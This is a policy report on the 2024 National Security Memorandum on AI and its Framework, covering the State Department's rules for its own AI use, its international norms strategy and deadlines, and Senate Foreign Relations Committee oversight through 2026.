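# The State Department and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee under the 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

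## What the memorandum and its Framework required

On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), an order to federal agencies on how to develop, use and govern artificial intelligence for national security. The White House published it as the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), along with a shorter rulebook, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the Framework). Together they gave the State Department diplomatic work, chiefly a strategy for promoting international norms on AI, and internal work on rules for its own use of AI. President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

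The State Department conducts American diplomacy and issues visas abroad. Staff at its 270 embassies and consulates wrote an average of 6,300 cables (formal reports from diplomatic posts) a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal IT projects. That volume gives State an obvious use for AI, but a faulty tool used in visa work could do real harm to individuals.

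The Senate Foreign Relations Committee oversees the State Department, considers the president's nominees for its senior posts and drafts the laws that authorize its work. Biden could issue the memorandum, and Trump could withdraw it, without the committee's consent.

### A presidential order and its origin

A national security memorandum binds agencies as a presidential directive rather than a statute. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, explained that presidents can generally revoke, replace or modify a predecessor's memoranda without permission from Congress. Shaw added that a president can also informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out some provisions before issuing any formal document. Both options mattered for State because most of its deadlines fell after Trump took office on 20 January 2025.

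The memorandum began as an assignment in an earlier order. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was a government-wide directive on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and its section 4.8 called for a separate memorandum on AI in national security. (Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office. The memorandum was a separate instrument and stayed in force.)

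The Framework is separate from the safeguards for ordinary federal uses of AI, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agency management, set in memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed M-24-10's scope but objected that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement undercut its protections. In a July letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), civil-society groups asked the administration to use M-24-10 as the baseline for the coming national security rules. The White House roughly did so. The National Security Memorandum describes the Framework as M-24-10's national security counterpart, to be as consistent with it as feasible.

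Biden set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to cultivate a stable and responsible system of international AI governance. Shaw counted more than 80 compulsory tasks for agencies in support of these objectives. A classified annex covered matters such as adversaries' use of AI. State's yearly progress reports also had to cover any tasks in the annex, so the public text may not contain everything Biden told the department to do.

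### Which rulebook governed a given tool

For any AI tool at State, the first step was to determine whether it was a component of a national security system. Federal law defines such a system as one that involves intelligence, cryptology, military command, weapons, or work critical to a military or intelligence mission, or one that carries classified information. Most routine payroll and personnel software falls outside this definition.

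If the answer was yes, the Framework applied. Otherwise, the use fell under M-24-10 and later OMB's replacement, M-25-21, which kept the idea of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. On paper there was no gap, because the White House specified that all federal AI use fell under one rulebook or the other.

The Framework always treated intelligence agencies as "covered agencies." It covered other departments only when they used AI as a component of a national security system, so for most of the State Department, coverage depended on how each AI tool was used. The exception was the department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, which belongs to the intelligence community. The rules applied only to the AI function, not to the rest of the system it was part of.

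State already sorted its tools this way. *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Graviss, 2024), written by the department's Chief Data and AI Officer a month before the National Security Memorandum, described an annual survey of AI uses across the department. State left uses that met the legal definition of a national security system out of its public inventory and reported only aggregate figures for them. An outsider reading the inventory would therefore learn about State's translation and document tools but very little about the tools the Framework governed.

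### Prohibited, high-impact and personnel uses

The White House put nine uses off limits. Four of them bear closely on diplomatic and consular work. A covered agency could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of rights under the Constitution and domestic law, such as free expression and assembly;
- unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer;
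- make the final determination of a person's immigration classification, or of their entry or admission into the United States;
- circulate reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning to the reader.

The other five covered unlawful discrimination, inferring people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, inferring traits such as religion or politics from biometric data alone, estimating civilian casualties without rigorous testing and trained supervision, and removing the human from decisions on nuclear weapons.

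A tool that weighed protected speech together with one other factor would not be profiling anyone "solely" for speech, at least on a literal reading. One expert whose reaction Just Security published thought the Framework more promising than the memorandum, but worried that the memorandum's exceptions might turn out to be very large loopholes.

High-impact uses were lawful but needed safeguards. The general definition covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, rights, safety or democratic values. The White House also listed activities for which agencies had to presume high impact whenever AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. That test is easier to meet than "principal basis". The list included real-time biometric tracking for military or police action, labelling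 someone a suspected terrorist or other security threat in a way that could affect their liberty or immigration status, and determining immigration classification or admission. It also included the activities that M-24-10 treated as affecting safety or rights, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration.

Another category protected the government's own staff. It applied when AI output was a "significant basis" for a decision with a legal, material or similar effect on a service member, a civilian federal employee or someone with a job offer. Decisions about hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and performance ratings triggered the presumption.

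A case at State shows how hard it is to draw the boundaries of this category. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) describes a plan to use StateChat, an in-house chatbot built on Palantir and Microsoft technology, to pick the foreign service officers who sit on annual promotion panels. The panels would still decide the promotions, so one could argue either way about whether StateChat's output would be a significant basis for any one officer's promotion. It is also unknown whether the Framework applied to StateChat at all, since that depends on the system the chatbot ran on.

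### The minimum practices

Covered agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following a set of minimum practices before using high-impact AI. This applied to tools already in service as well as new ones. For each tool, the agency had to do roughly the following:

1. Write a risk and impact assessment. This set out the tool's purpose, its expected benefit, the ways it could fail and the quality of its data, and it was supposed to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not to use the tool.
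2. Test the tool in a realistic context, preferably with a pilot or limited release before wider use.
3. Have a reviewer from outside the development team evaluate the tool for its planned use and give the results to the agency's AI governance board.
4. Look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, including large differences in accuracy between demographic groups where that was relevant.
5. Keep humans responsible. Operators needed training on the tool's limits, someone had to be clearly accountable for decisions based on it, and the agency had to counter "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.
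6. Monitor the tool in use, with regular tests and periodic human reviews.

The independent review was the weakest of these requirements. Agencies had to arrange one only "to the extent practicable", and the reviewer could be the Chief AI Officer, the official in charge of promoting AI within the agency.

For tools affecting federal personnel, agencies also had to consult the workforce, tell people when AI had informed an adverse decision about them, and offer a human review to anyone who wanted to dispute the result. The phrases "as appropriate" or "where practicable" qualified most of these requirements.

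Each covered agency also needed a Chief AI Officer and an AI governance board within 60 days. State already had both. The White House wanted the Chief AI Officer, or someone that officer designated, to chair the board, but at State, according to Graviss, a deputy secretary chaired it and the Chief Data and AI Officer was vice-chair.

### The inventory and the waivers

Each covered agency had to list its high-impact uses every year and send the list to the National Security Advisor, the president's chief aide on security policy. Each entry described the tool, its purpose and benefits, its risks and how the agency was managing them. Agencies did not have to publish this inventory, but department heads had to keep public, unclassified lists of any prohibited or high-impact categories they added.

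An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a minimum practice for a particular tool for up to one year, and could renew the waiver. A waiver required a written determination, specific to the system and its context, that following the practice would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, or increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety. The officer had to consult civil liberties and privacy officials or other relevant staff, and could not delegate the power.

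Waivers had to be reported quickly, but mostly within the executive branch. The officer had to tell agency leadership immediately, and the department head and the National Security Advisor within three days. Privacy officers had to include the waivers in an annual report that existing law already required. Department heads also had to publish a yearly count of waivers, but departments other than Defense had to do so only "as appropriate".

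The text did not bar a single official from promoting AI adoption, serving as the independent reviewer of a tool, and excusing that tool from a safeguard.

### State's own guidance

The Framework set minimum requirements, and Biden told eight named departments and offices, including State, to add their own rules. The Secretary of State had until 22 April 2025 to issue or update guidance on AI governance and risk management for national security systems. The National Security Advisor was to see the guidance before its release. The White House wanted it to be unclassified and public as far as feasible, with a classified annex if necessary, and wanted each department to review its guidance every year.

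No such guidance from State appears in the public record. That is weak evidence that State never wrote any, because the department could have issued it internally or judged that publication was not feasible. But the deadline came three months into an administration that had already revoked the parent executive order, so the work may well have stalled.

State already had work to build on. In September 2024, Graviss reported that the department was drafting risk guidance under M-24-10 for its Foreign Affairs Manual, the department's internal rulebook. The owner of a tool that might affect rights or safety would need the Chief Data and AI Officer's approval, certify compliance each year, and shut down the tool if it failed. Extending that procedure to national security systems looks like a modest job. In 2025, State instead published an Enterprise Data and AI Strategy, released on 30 September.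 MeriTalk reported that it included plans to equip diplomats with AI tools and improve the department's data infrastructure.

### A hypothetical case: screening visa applicants

Suppose that State ran a tool on a classified system that compared visa applicants with intelligence records and gave each one a risk score, which a consular officer saw before deciding the case. (This is an invented example.)

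The Framework applies because the tool runs on a classified system, which makes it a component of a national security system. If the same software ran on an ordinary unclassified visa database, OMB's rules would apply instead.

The prohibitions bar the tool from making the final decision on entry or admission. That alone might not cover visas, because a visa only allows a traveller to ask for admission, and a border officer decides whether to grant it. But the ban also covers a person's "immigration classification", and a visa places its holder in a particular class, so the sensible reading is that software could not refuse a visa by itself and the consular officer has to decide.

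If the score significantly influences the officer's decision, State must presume the tool is high-impact and must carry out the assessment, testing, review and monitoring before using it.

If State urgently needed the tool to respond to a threat before anyone had tested it realistically, the Chief AI Officer could waive the testing requirement for up to a year. The officer would have to give written reasons and notify the Secretary and the National Security Advisor within three days. No waiver could let the tool refuse visas on its own, because waivers apply only to the minimum practices, not the prohibitions.

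However, the measures against automation bias and the requirement of appropriate human oversight are also minimum practices, so under the text a Chief AI Officer could waive them too. The officer handling a case would still formally make the final decision, but the ban on final determinations by AI does not settle whether an overworked officer who approves every score is really deciding anything.

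In March 2025 a real programme came close to this example. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), senior State Department officials described an effort called "Catch and Revoke", in which AI would help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. One official said that a post that seemed to endorse the attack of 7 October 2023 could be grounds for revoking a visa. The sourcing is decent but narrow, since KSL's *State Department to reportedly use AI to revoke visas of students* attributed the AI element to Axios. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group critical of the programme, called its full scope unclear. In June, *State Department restarts foreign student visa process* (Lee and Zhang, 2025) reported that new applicants would have to unlock their social media accounts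 for review.

Axios did not identify the tool or the system that hosted it, so it is unknown whether the Framework applied. If it did, the use would very likely have been high-impact, since it involved flagging people as security threats in order to decide whether they could stay in the country. The minimum practices were not due for about another six weeks, but the ban on profiling people solely for protected expression had no grace period. A dispute over the ban would probably have depended on the meaning of "solely" and on how far the officials' statutory power to revoke visas on security grounds made the speech a lawful basis for action.

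### The argument over the rules

The civil-liberties case for the Framework starts with the programmes to which agencies would add AI. The groups behind the Brennan Center letter argued that many of these had never been meaningfully tested to see whether they worked, and relied on vague standards and weak safeguards even before AI was added. The Framework's duty to test a tool, and to drop it if the benefits do not outweigh the risks, directly addresses those concerns. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, defended the Framework on similar grounds after Trump rescinded it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) credits the Framework with concrete steps to protect rights, and faults NSPM-11 for telling agencies to respect civil liberties with little indication of how.

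The same groups had been less favorable when the Framework was new. EPIC complained in *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) that oversight was left mostly to each agency, with no clear requirement for independent checks and little detail on public reporting. Miller (2024) reported in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* that the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology also thought the memorandum relied too much on agencies policing themselves. The Chief AI Officer's overlapping powers support their criticism.

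The opposite complaint is that such rules slow adoption. In NSPM-11, the White House blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption", and its accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) accused Biden's memorandum of burdening adoption with "ideological mandates".

Biden's National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, had tried to answer this in advance. In his speech launching the memorandum, he argued that "uncertainty breeds caution" and that safety standards had let early trains run faster. In *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued more specifically that officials in large bureaucracies avoid new tools for fear of breaking rules they have never heard of, and that a clear list of banned uses and approval procedures relieves that fear.

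Neither side offered much evidence. The two Trump documents name no project that the Framework delayed, and the railway analogy does not measure the Framework's effects. The Framework's text suggests that the burden was real but fell mainly on certain uses. Agencies had to check every existing or planned use against the definitions, but the more demanding work of assessment, testing and review was mandatory only for high-impact and personnel uses, and even then an agency could seek a waiver. A chatbot that summarized cables for a desk officer would not normally have required most of this work.

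## The diplomatic tasks given to the State Department and their deadlines

Besides the rules for its own tools, State received one large diplomatic task, which was to produce a strategy for promoting international norms on AI. It also received smaller tasks involving visas, investment, allies and staff. Only one of the deadlines fell before Biden left office.

### The norms strategy

In section 5(c) of the memorandum, the White House gave State 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to produce a strategy for advancing "international AI governance norms", meaning shared expectations about how governments and companies should build and use AI. State had to lead the work and coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security, the US Mission to the United Nations, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

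The strategy had to cover relations with allies and partners, individually and in groups. It also had to give guidance on dealing with competitors and set out an approach to working in the United Nations, the G7 (a group of seven large, wealthy democracies) and technical organizations.

The White House wanted these tasks to serve two aims. The first was to develop and promote shared definitions, norms and standards for safe AI around the world. The second was to promote responsible use of AI for national security, in line with democratic values and international law. For the second aim, State had to advance the norms in the memorandum and in the Political Declaration, an earlier US-led statement on military AI. In effect, Biden wanted State to persuade other governments to adopt safeguards like those he was imposing on American agencies.

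"Competitors" mainly meant China, although the memorandum never names it, as CSIS pointed out. In *Noteworthy* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) the day after the memorandum, Bill Drexel called China one of the trickier issues in AI diplomacy and observed that US-Chinese talks had not yet led to tangible action. The public text does not settle whether State should seek agreements with China, build a coalition without it, or try both.

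The norms also had to match US domestic policy as closely as possible, including Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10. Michael Depp, also at CNAS, thought this consistency was essential if the United States wanted other countries to follow its lead. But it also made the strategy more vulnerable to changes in that policy. Trump revoked the executive order 32 days before the strategy was due, so State would have had to finish it without one of its two domestic models.

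### The international texts behind it

State did not have to start from scratch. The White House named four international texts for it to build on:

- The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, released in October 2023, asks developers to take 11 voluntary actions, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and publicly reporting their limitations.
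- The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy forum of mostly wealthy countries, date from 2019 and were the first intergovernmental standard on AI, with 47 adherents by the time of their May 2024 revision, according to the OECD (2024).
- UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, from March 2024, calls for trustworthy AI that respects human rights and for wider access to the technology in developing countries.
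- The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, sets out ten measures for armed forces that use AI.

None of these is legally binding. The G7 code is for developers, the UN resolution excludes military AI, and the Political Declaration covers only military AI. None specifically addresses civilian intelligence agencies or visa screening, so in those areas State would have had little to work from except the memorandum and the Framework.

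The Political Declaration mattered most for the national security half of the strategy. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) goes through it paragraph by paragraph. Steene, a Defense Department adviser, helped develop the declaration. Its measures include legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, staff training to counter automation bias, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. "Military AI" here includes payroll and promotion software as well as weapons.

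States that endorse the Declaration say they will carry out these measures and release "appropriate" information about how they do so. Their compliance is hard for anyone else to verify. For example, one measure is that systems should be auditable, but Steene and Jenks explained that this means auditable by a country's own defense personnel. Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, described the Declaration as neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation, and noted that the final version had dropped the original's norms on nuclear weapons. The Framework prohibited removing the human from nuclear decisions, so Biden's domestic rules went further on this point than the Declaration that State was promoting abroad.

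### State's diplomacy before January 2025

State had spent more than a year and a half recruiting endorsers for the Declaration when Biden signed the memorandum. The Declaration had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023 and 47 later that month, according to Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. The total reached 54 in March 2024. Five days after the memorandum, the deputy defense secretary put it at "almost 60", according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024). The Declaration gained 22 countries in about the first five months of open recruitment, but only about five in the next seven.

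State had also begun to turn the endorsements into practical work. On 19 and 20 March 2024, State, the Defense Department and the University of Maryland's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) co-hosted the first plenary meeting under the Declaration, with 161 representatives of 60 countries. CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the Military Domain* describes briefings by South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands on how they were applying the principles, and three working groups, on accountability, oversight and assurance. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal agreed to lead a year of this work with the United States, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). That year would have ended about a month after the norms strategy was due, so the strategy was an obvious place to set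 out the groups' next steps.

The UN resolution came the day after the plenary. Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, reported that the General Assembly adopted the American draft without a vote and with more than 120 co-sponsors. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, hoped that the negotiations would serve as a model for talks on military AI. However, broad support was easier to get for a text that demanded little. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) explains that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules and starts no process for drafting a treaty.

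China's choices fit that explanation. It co-sponsored the UN resolution, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024), and in July 2024 the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The two governments also held talks on AI safety in Geneva that May. But China was not among the Declaration's endorsers in November 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*. It also declined to join the "Blueprint for Action" on military AI that 63 countries adopted at a summit in Seoul in September 2024. India and Israel declined too, according to Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

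The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, further complicated the strategy. Palayer and Bruun reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in July 2024 for a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In November, a General Assembly committee backed an Austrian proposal for consultations in New York during 2025. Austria was also helping to lead the voluntary work under the Declaration, so a government could support both approaches. State would still have needed a position on how the two related, since its strategy had to include an approach to the United Nations.

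### Visas, investment, allies and staff

The memorandum also required the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security to use "all available legal authorities" to help bring people with skills in AI and related fields, such as chip design, to the United States quickly. This was a continuing duty with no deadline.

The National Security Advisor also had until 22 January 2025 to convene agencies about faster visa processing for applicants who work with sensitive technologies. The text does not name State in this task, but State's consular officers would have had to carry out most changes. One option for discussion was to narrow the criteria for security advisory opinions, in which an officer refers an application to Washington for extra checks before deciding it.

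Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS pointed out that the memorandum defines neither "sensitive technologies" nor the "appropriate vetting" meant to accompany faster entry. Someone would have had to decide, for example, how much an applicant's ties to a rival country should count. Her colleague Paul Scharre argued that easing entry for top foreign scientists was one of the most important things the government could do to keep the US lead in AI. But Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the CNAS technology programme, observed that changes to the immigration system usually need Congress. The memorandum could only direct State to make better use of the powers it had.

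State, Defense, Energy, Commerce and the intelligence agencies were to use existing authorities to invest public money, and encourage private investment, in strategic AI technologies at home and abroad. They also had to assess whether they needed new authorities, but the assessment had no deadline and they were not instructed to send it to anyone.

Defense, in coordination with State and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, had 150 days, until 23 March 2025, to study whether the United States could develop and share more AI with selected allies. The White House asked for a list of potential countries, forums for approaching them, ideas for joint projects, ways to test the results at the right level of classification, and existing agreements to build on. Noah Greene of CNAS thought the practical obstacles were considerable. American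 rules still prevented the United States from sharing some AI-enabled systems with allies, and joint defense projects tend to be slow. He suggested exempting some European allies from those rules and starting with cheaper, simpler systems.

State had until 21 February to identify training to improve its staff's AI skills, and had to revise its hiring and retention policies during its regular reviews. Its Chief AI Officer also had to join a coordination group, led jointly by ODNI and Defense, with counterparts from ten other agencies and offices. The group had to harmonize policies on AI in national security systems and set up a committee on hiring AI specialists.

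Finally, State had to give the President a detailed report on its work on every task, with a plan for further action. The first report was due after 270 days, and State had to submit a new one annually for at least five years.

### The calendar

| Task | Lead | Due date | What would show completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form the coordination group | ODNI and Defense as co-chairs | 8 December 2024 (day 45) | A functioning group with State's Chief AI Officer as a member |
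| Hold a meeting on faster visas | National Security Advisor | 22 January 2025 (day 90) | The meeting itself |
| Set up the committee on AI hiring | Coordination group | 22 January 2025 (day 90) | A functioning committee |
| Write the norms strategy | State | 21 February 2025 (day 120) | A finished strategy with the required contents |
| Identify AI training for staff | State, consulting OMB | 21 February 2025 (day 120) | A list of training opportunities |
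| Study joint AI development with allies | Defense, with State and ODNI | 23 March 2025 (day 150) | A study with the five required elements |
| Issue guidance on State's own AI use | State | 22 April 2025 (day 180) | Guidance, public where feasible |
| Report to the President | State | 21 July 2025 (day 270), then yearly | A report and a plan for further action |
| Report jointly on AI coordination | Coordination group | 24 October 2025 (day 365), then yearly | A report to the National Security Advisor |
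| Attract AI talent | State, Defense and Homeland Security | Continuing | Nothing specified |
| Invest in strategic AI technologies | State and four others | None | Nothing specified, apart from an undated assessment of the need for new powers |
| Revise hiring policies | State, for its own staff | At regular policy reviews | Revised policies |

Trump took office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after the memorandum of 24 October 2024. The visa meeting was due two days after the inauguration, and the norms strategy, which had a 120-day deadline, was due 32 days after it. State's first report to the President on these tasks was due 182 days into the new administration, so it would go to a president who had not set them.

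Biden was therefore president for about 73% of the time State had to write the norms strategy. State could have finished early, but the memorandum included no incentive to do so, and after the election on 5 November the drafters knew that Trump's appointees would decide what to do with their work.

The White House could have anticipated most of this. Biden was not running, so a new president was certain to be in office for most of the deadlines, as CSIS noted at the time. Chilukuri warned that any deadline after 20 January would depend on the next administration choosing "to take up the baton". Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a Pentagon post responsible for military AI policy, said that the tasks and deadlines came out of months of discussion among agencies, according to Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift*. That may explain why agencies thought the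 timetable workable, but the discussions did not protect the work from a change of president. An 80-day deadline for the strategy would not have bound Trump either, but State would have been more likely to leave behind a finished document for allies and Congress to refer to.

### What outsiders could check

The memorandum as a whole had a similar mix of firm and vague tasks. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI* counted 30 directives with explicit deadlines and dozens without. Of State's tasks, the strategy, the guidance and the reports were in principle the easiest to check, because that only required finding out whether each document existed.

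In practice, outsiders could check much less, because the norms strategy, the allies study and the yearly report, unlike the guidance on State's own AI use, came with no expectation of publication. The strategy also had no named recipient. If State published nothing, the public could not tell whether the strategy had been finished.

State could also have met the 21 February deadline with a document that covered every required topic, without persuading any government of anything. The memorandum says that the strategy itself must "develop and promote" international norms, which blurs the difference between writing a plan and carrying it out. The training task was easier still, since State only had to identify opportunities and had no deadline for training anyone.

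The yearly report was the main check on the open-ended tasks. State would have had to tell the President what it had done about talent and investment, even without a target to meet. The report could have been useful to a White House that wanted the work done, but of little use to anyone outside it.

### Supporters and critics of the diplomatic part

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called the diplomatic section the memorandum's "weakest and most underdeveloped" in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (Castro, 2024). He argued that the European Union was already enforcing stricter rules, that American declarations were unlikely to sway China, and that Chinese investment would matter more than norms in developing countries. In comments to Roll Call, he asked what the United States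 was "actually doing" to bring African countries to its side. Castro did support working with allies on AI development, so his objection was mainly to the campaign for norms.

Horowitz disagreed, telling Roll Call that the Declaration's more than 50 endorsers showed the United States was already leading by setting strong norms. Owen Daniels assessed the memorandum in *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He thought it reinforced the Declaration and signalled to allies and competitors that the United States intended to develop military AI responsibly, but he left open whether competitors would believe the signal or make similar commitments.

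The record up to January 2025 partly supports both sides. State had shown that it could assemble large coalitions quickly, and even get China's support for a civilian text that set no rules. But China had not joined the effort on military AI, where the memorandum asked for the most, and the number of endorsers does not show whether any army changed its behavior. Castro's point about developing countries is also fair, because the memorandum provided no money for the strategy. But USAID was one of the strategy's required co-authors, and the stated goals included equitable access to AI's benefits, so State had room to offer more than principles.

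According to Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS, American controls on exports of advanced chips had led several countries to worry that Washington would decide by itself who could have advanced AI, and some were trying to build their own in response. State was supposed to persuade these same governments to accept American norms, but no strategy from State could have resolved their worry alone. Gertz argued that the United States had to show it would not overuse export controls to hoard AI.

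## How Congress and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee responded

The memorandum gave Congress no part in checking State's work, and even the yearly report went to the President. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (the Committee) therefore had to rely on its usual powers over the department. Its members discussed AI several times between 2023 and 2026. At first they asked whether voluntary norms could restrain China, and later they mostly discussed keeping China from getting advanced chips.

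### What the Committee could do

The Committee can call State Department officials to a public hearing and send them written questions afterwards. It can ask the president's nominees for senior posts at the department to make commitments before the Senate votes. It can also draft laws that create an office, give the department a duty or require it to report to Congress.

Of these, only a law binds the department. A nominee's promise depends on goodwill and on both sides later agreeing about what it meant. In June 2026, for example, Senator Jacky Rosen told Secretary of State Marco Rubio that he had promised at his confirmation hearing to support programmes for women and girls, and had then closed the office that ran them. Rubio replied that State's regional bureaus had taken over the work, according to Rev's transcript, *State Department Senate Budget Hearing*.

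Requests for information are weaker still. At the same hearing, Jeanne Shaheen, the Committee's senior Democrat, listed six briefing requests that State had left unanswered for 33 to 435 days (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Ranking Member Shaheen Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*). None concerned AI, so they do not prove that State would have withheld the norms strategy, but a senator who wanted to read it would have had to ask in the same way. Rubio said he had briefed senators many times in other settings.

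The chair decides which hearings the Committee holds, and in 2026 the chairman, Jim Risch, was a Republican, like the president. In his opening statement, Risch praised State's reorganization as "executed quite well" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chairman Risch Opening Statement at Rubio Budget Hearing*).

By then Rubio was both Secretary of State and National Security Advisor, the two officials who had to be notified of any Framework waiver at State. His holding both jobs removed a check inside the executive branch. It also gave senators an unusual opportunity, because national security advisors rarely testify in public, but Rubio had to appear before them to defend State's budget.

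Congress could have learned of waivers through existing reports. Public Law 110-53, passed in 2007, requires the privacy and civil liberties officers of State and several other departments to report regularly to Congress, and under the Framework these officers were to include waivers. The law names the committees on the judiciary, intelligence, homeland security and government oversight as recipients, but not Foreign Relations. The reports also would not have covered the diplomatic tasks.

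### The hearing of November 2023

The Committee had questioned State about AI almost a year before Biden signed the memorandum. On 15 November 2023 it heard from Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy, who handled diplomacy on technology, and from Graviss, who handled the department's own use of AI. Ben Cardin, a Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Risch was the senior Republican. The full exchange is in the Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024).

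Fick described a plan that began with American companies. The White House had persuaded leading AI developers to make voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. The G7 code of conduct then drew heavily on those commitments, which Fick hoped would become the basis of "codes and frameworks for governments". He said the plan started with voluntary measures because they were quick and did not constrain innovation. The norms strategy that Biden later ordered would have formalized this approach.

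Graviss reported that his office had received more than 350 requests for help with data and AI projects in three years. A data scientist had joined the American delegation at the 2022 UN climate talks to model other countries' proposals during the negotiations. Another bureau was using AI to find evidence of war crimes in satellite images of Ukraine. State had also built a tool that sorted old cables into those to declassify, those to keep secret and those that needed a human reviewer. In State's own tests, the tool was more than 97 percent accurate and more than 60 percent faster than manual review alone. Because the tool handled classified cables, it may well have run on a system that the Framework later covered.

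He added that employees had taken 62,000 hours of training in data analysis and AI. State was therefore already identifying training opportunities for staff when the memorandum instructed it to do so.

The senators had few complaints about State's internal work but had doubts about its diplomacy. Cardin accepted that voluntary standards work "up to a point" with allies, but said that China, Russia and North Korea were not following them, and asked what incentives or penalties State was negotiating. Risch asked whether anyone in the room believed that China or Russia would comply voluntarily when it did not suit them. He argued that nobody should expect governments that misbehave in public to behave in a locked laboratory.

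Fick conceded most of this. He told Cardin that the United States could innovate faster than its rivals, deny them the most advanced chips through export controls, and build a broad coalition around shared norms. The norms would not stop an adversary, but they would give Washington "the legitimacy and the moral authority" to criticize conduct that fell outside an accepted standard. This aim is more modest than the memorandum's goal of promoting norms around the world, and easier to defend. Cardin was not satisfied. He compared the problem to sanctions, which Congress had sometimes forced on reluctant administrations, and warned that senators might have to act on their own.

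Fick also volunteered a difficulty with controls, telling Risch that preventing others from getting advanced software was "somewhere between very difficult and impossible", given that an isolated North Korea had built nuclear weapons under sanctions. But he thought controls on chips could help. FedScoop's *State Department officials say they're trying to set the tone globally* quoted him as calling America's reputation its greatest strength, but the phrase in the official transcript is "innovative advantage", which fits the rest of his testimony better.

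Bob Menendez, a Democrat and former chairman, asked how the United States could enforce an agreement with China to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Fick called this "exactly the right" question and referred him to colleagues elsewhere in State. He also told Menendez that the Political Declaration rested on a belief that lethal systems need a human in the loop. This overstated the Declaration, whose measures do not require a human to approve each use of force.

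Pete Ricketts, a Republican, also worried that the European Union's AI Act would slow American companies. Fick shared the concern and said he had just raised it with German and French leaders, including President Emmanuel Macron. He pointed out that the EU had drafted the act before the release of ChatGPT. When Biden later told State to develop common norms with allies, State was already trying to persuade its largest group of allies to drop part of their own approach.

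### Reactions to the memorandum

Two Democrats from Virginia, neither of them on the Committee, welcomed the memorandum within a day. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was pleased that it appeared to carry out many of his legislative proposals, such as promoting research on AI security. He also asked the administration to work with Congress on "a clearer strategy" for engaging companies about threats to AI systems across the supply chain (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senate Intelligence Chairman Mark R. Warner on President Biden's National Security Memorandum*, 2024).

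That request concerned the protection of American AI from theft and sabotage. Warner did not mention the norms strategy or the State Department.

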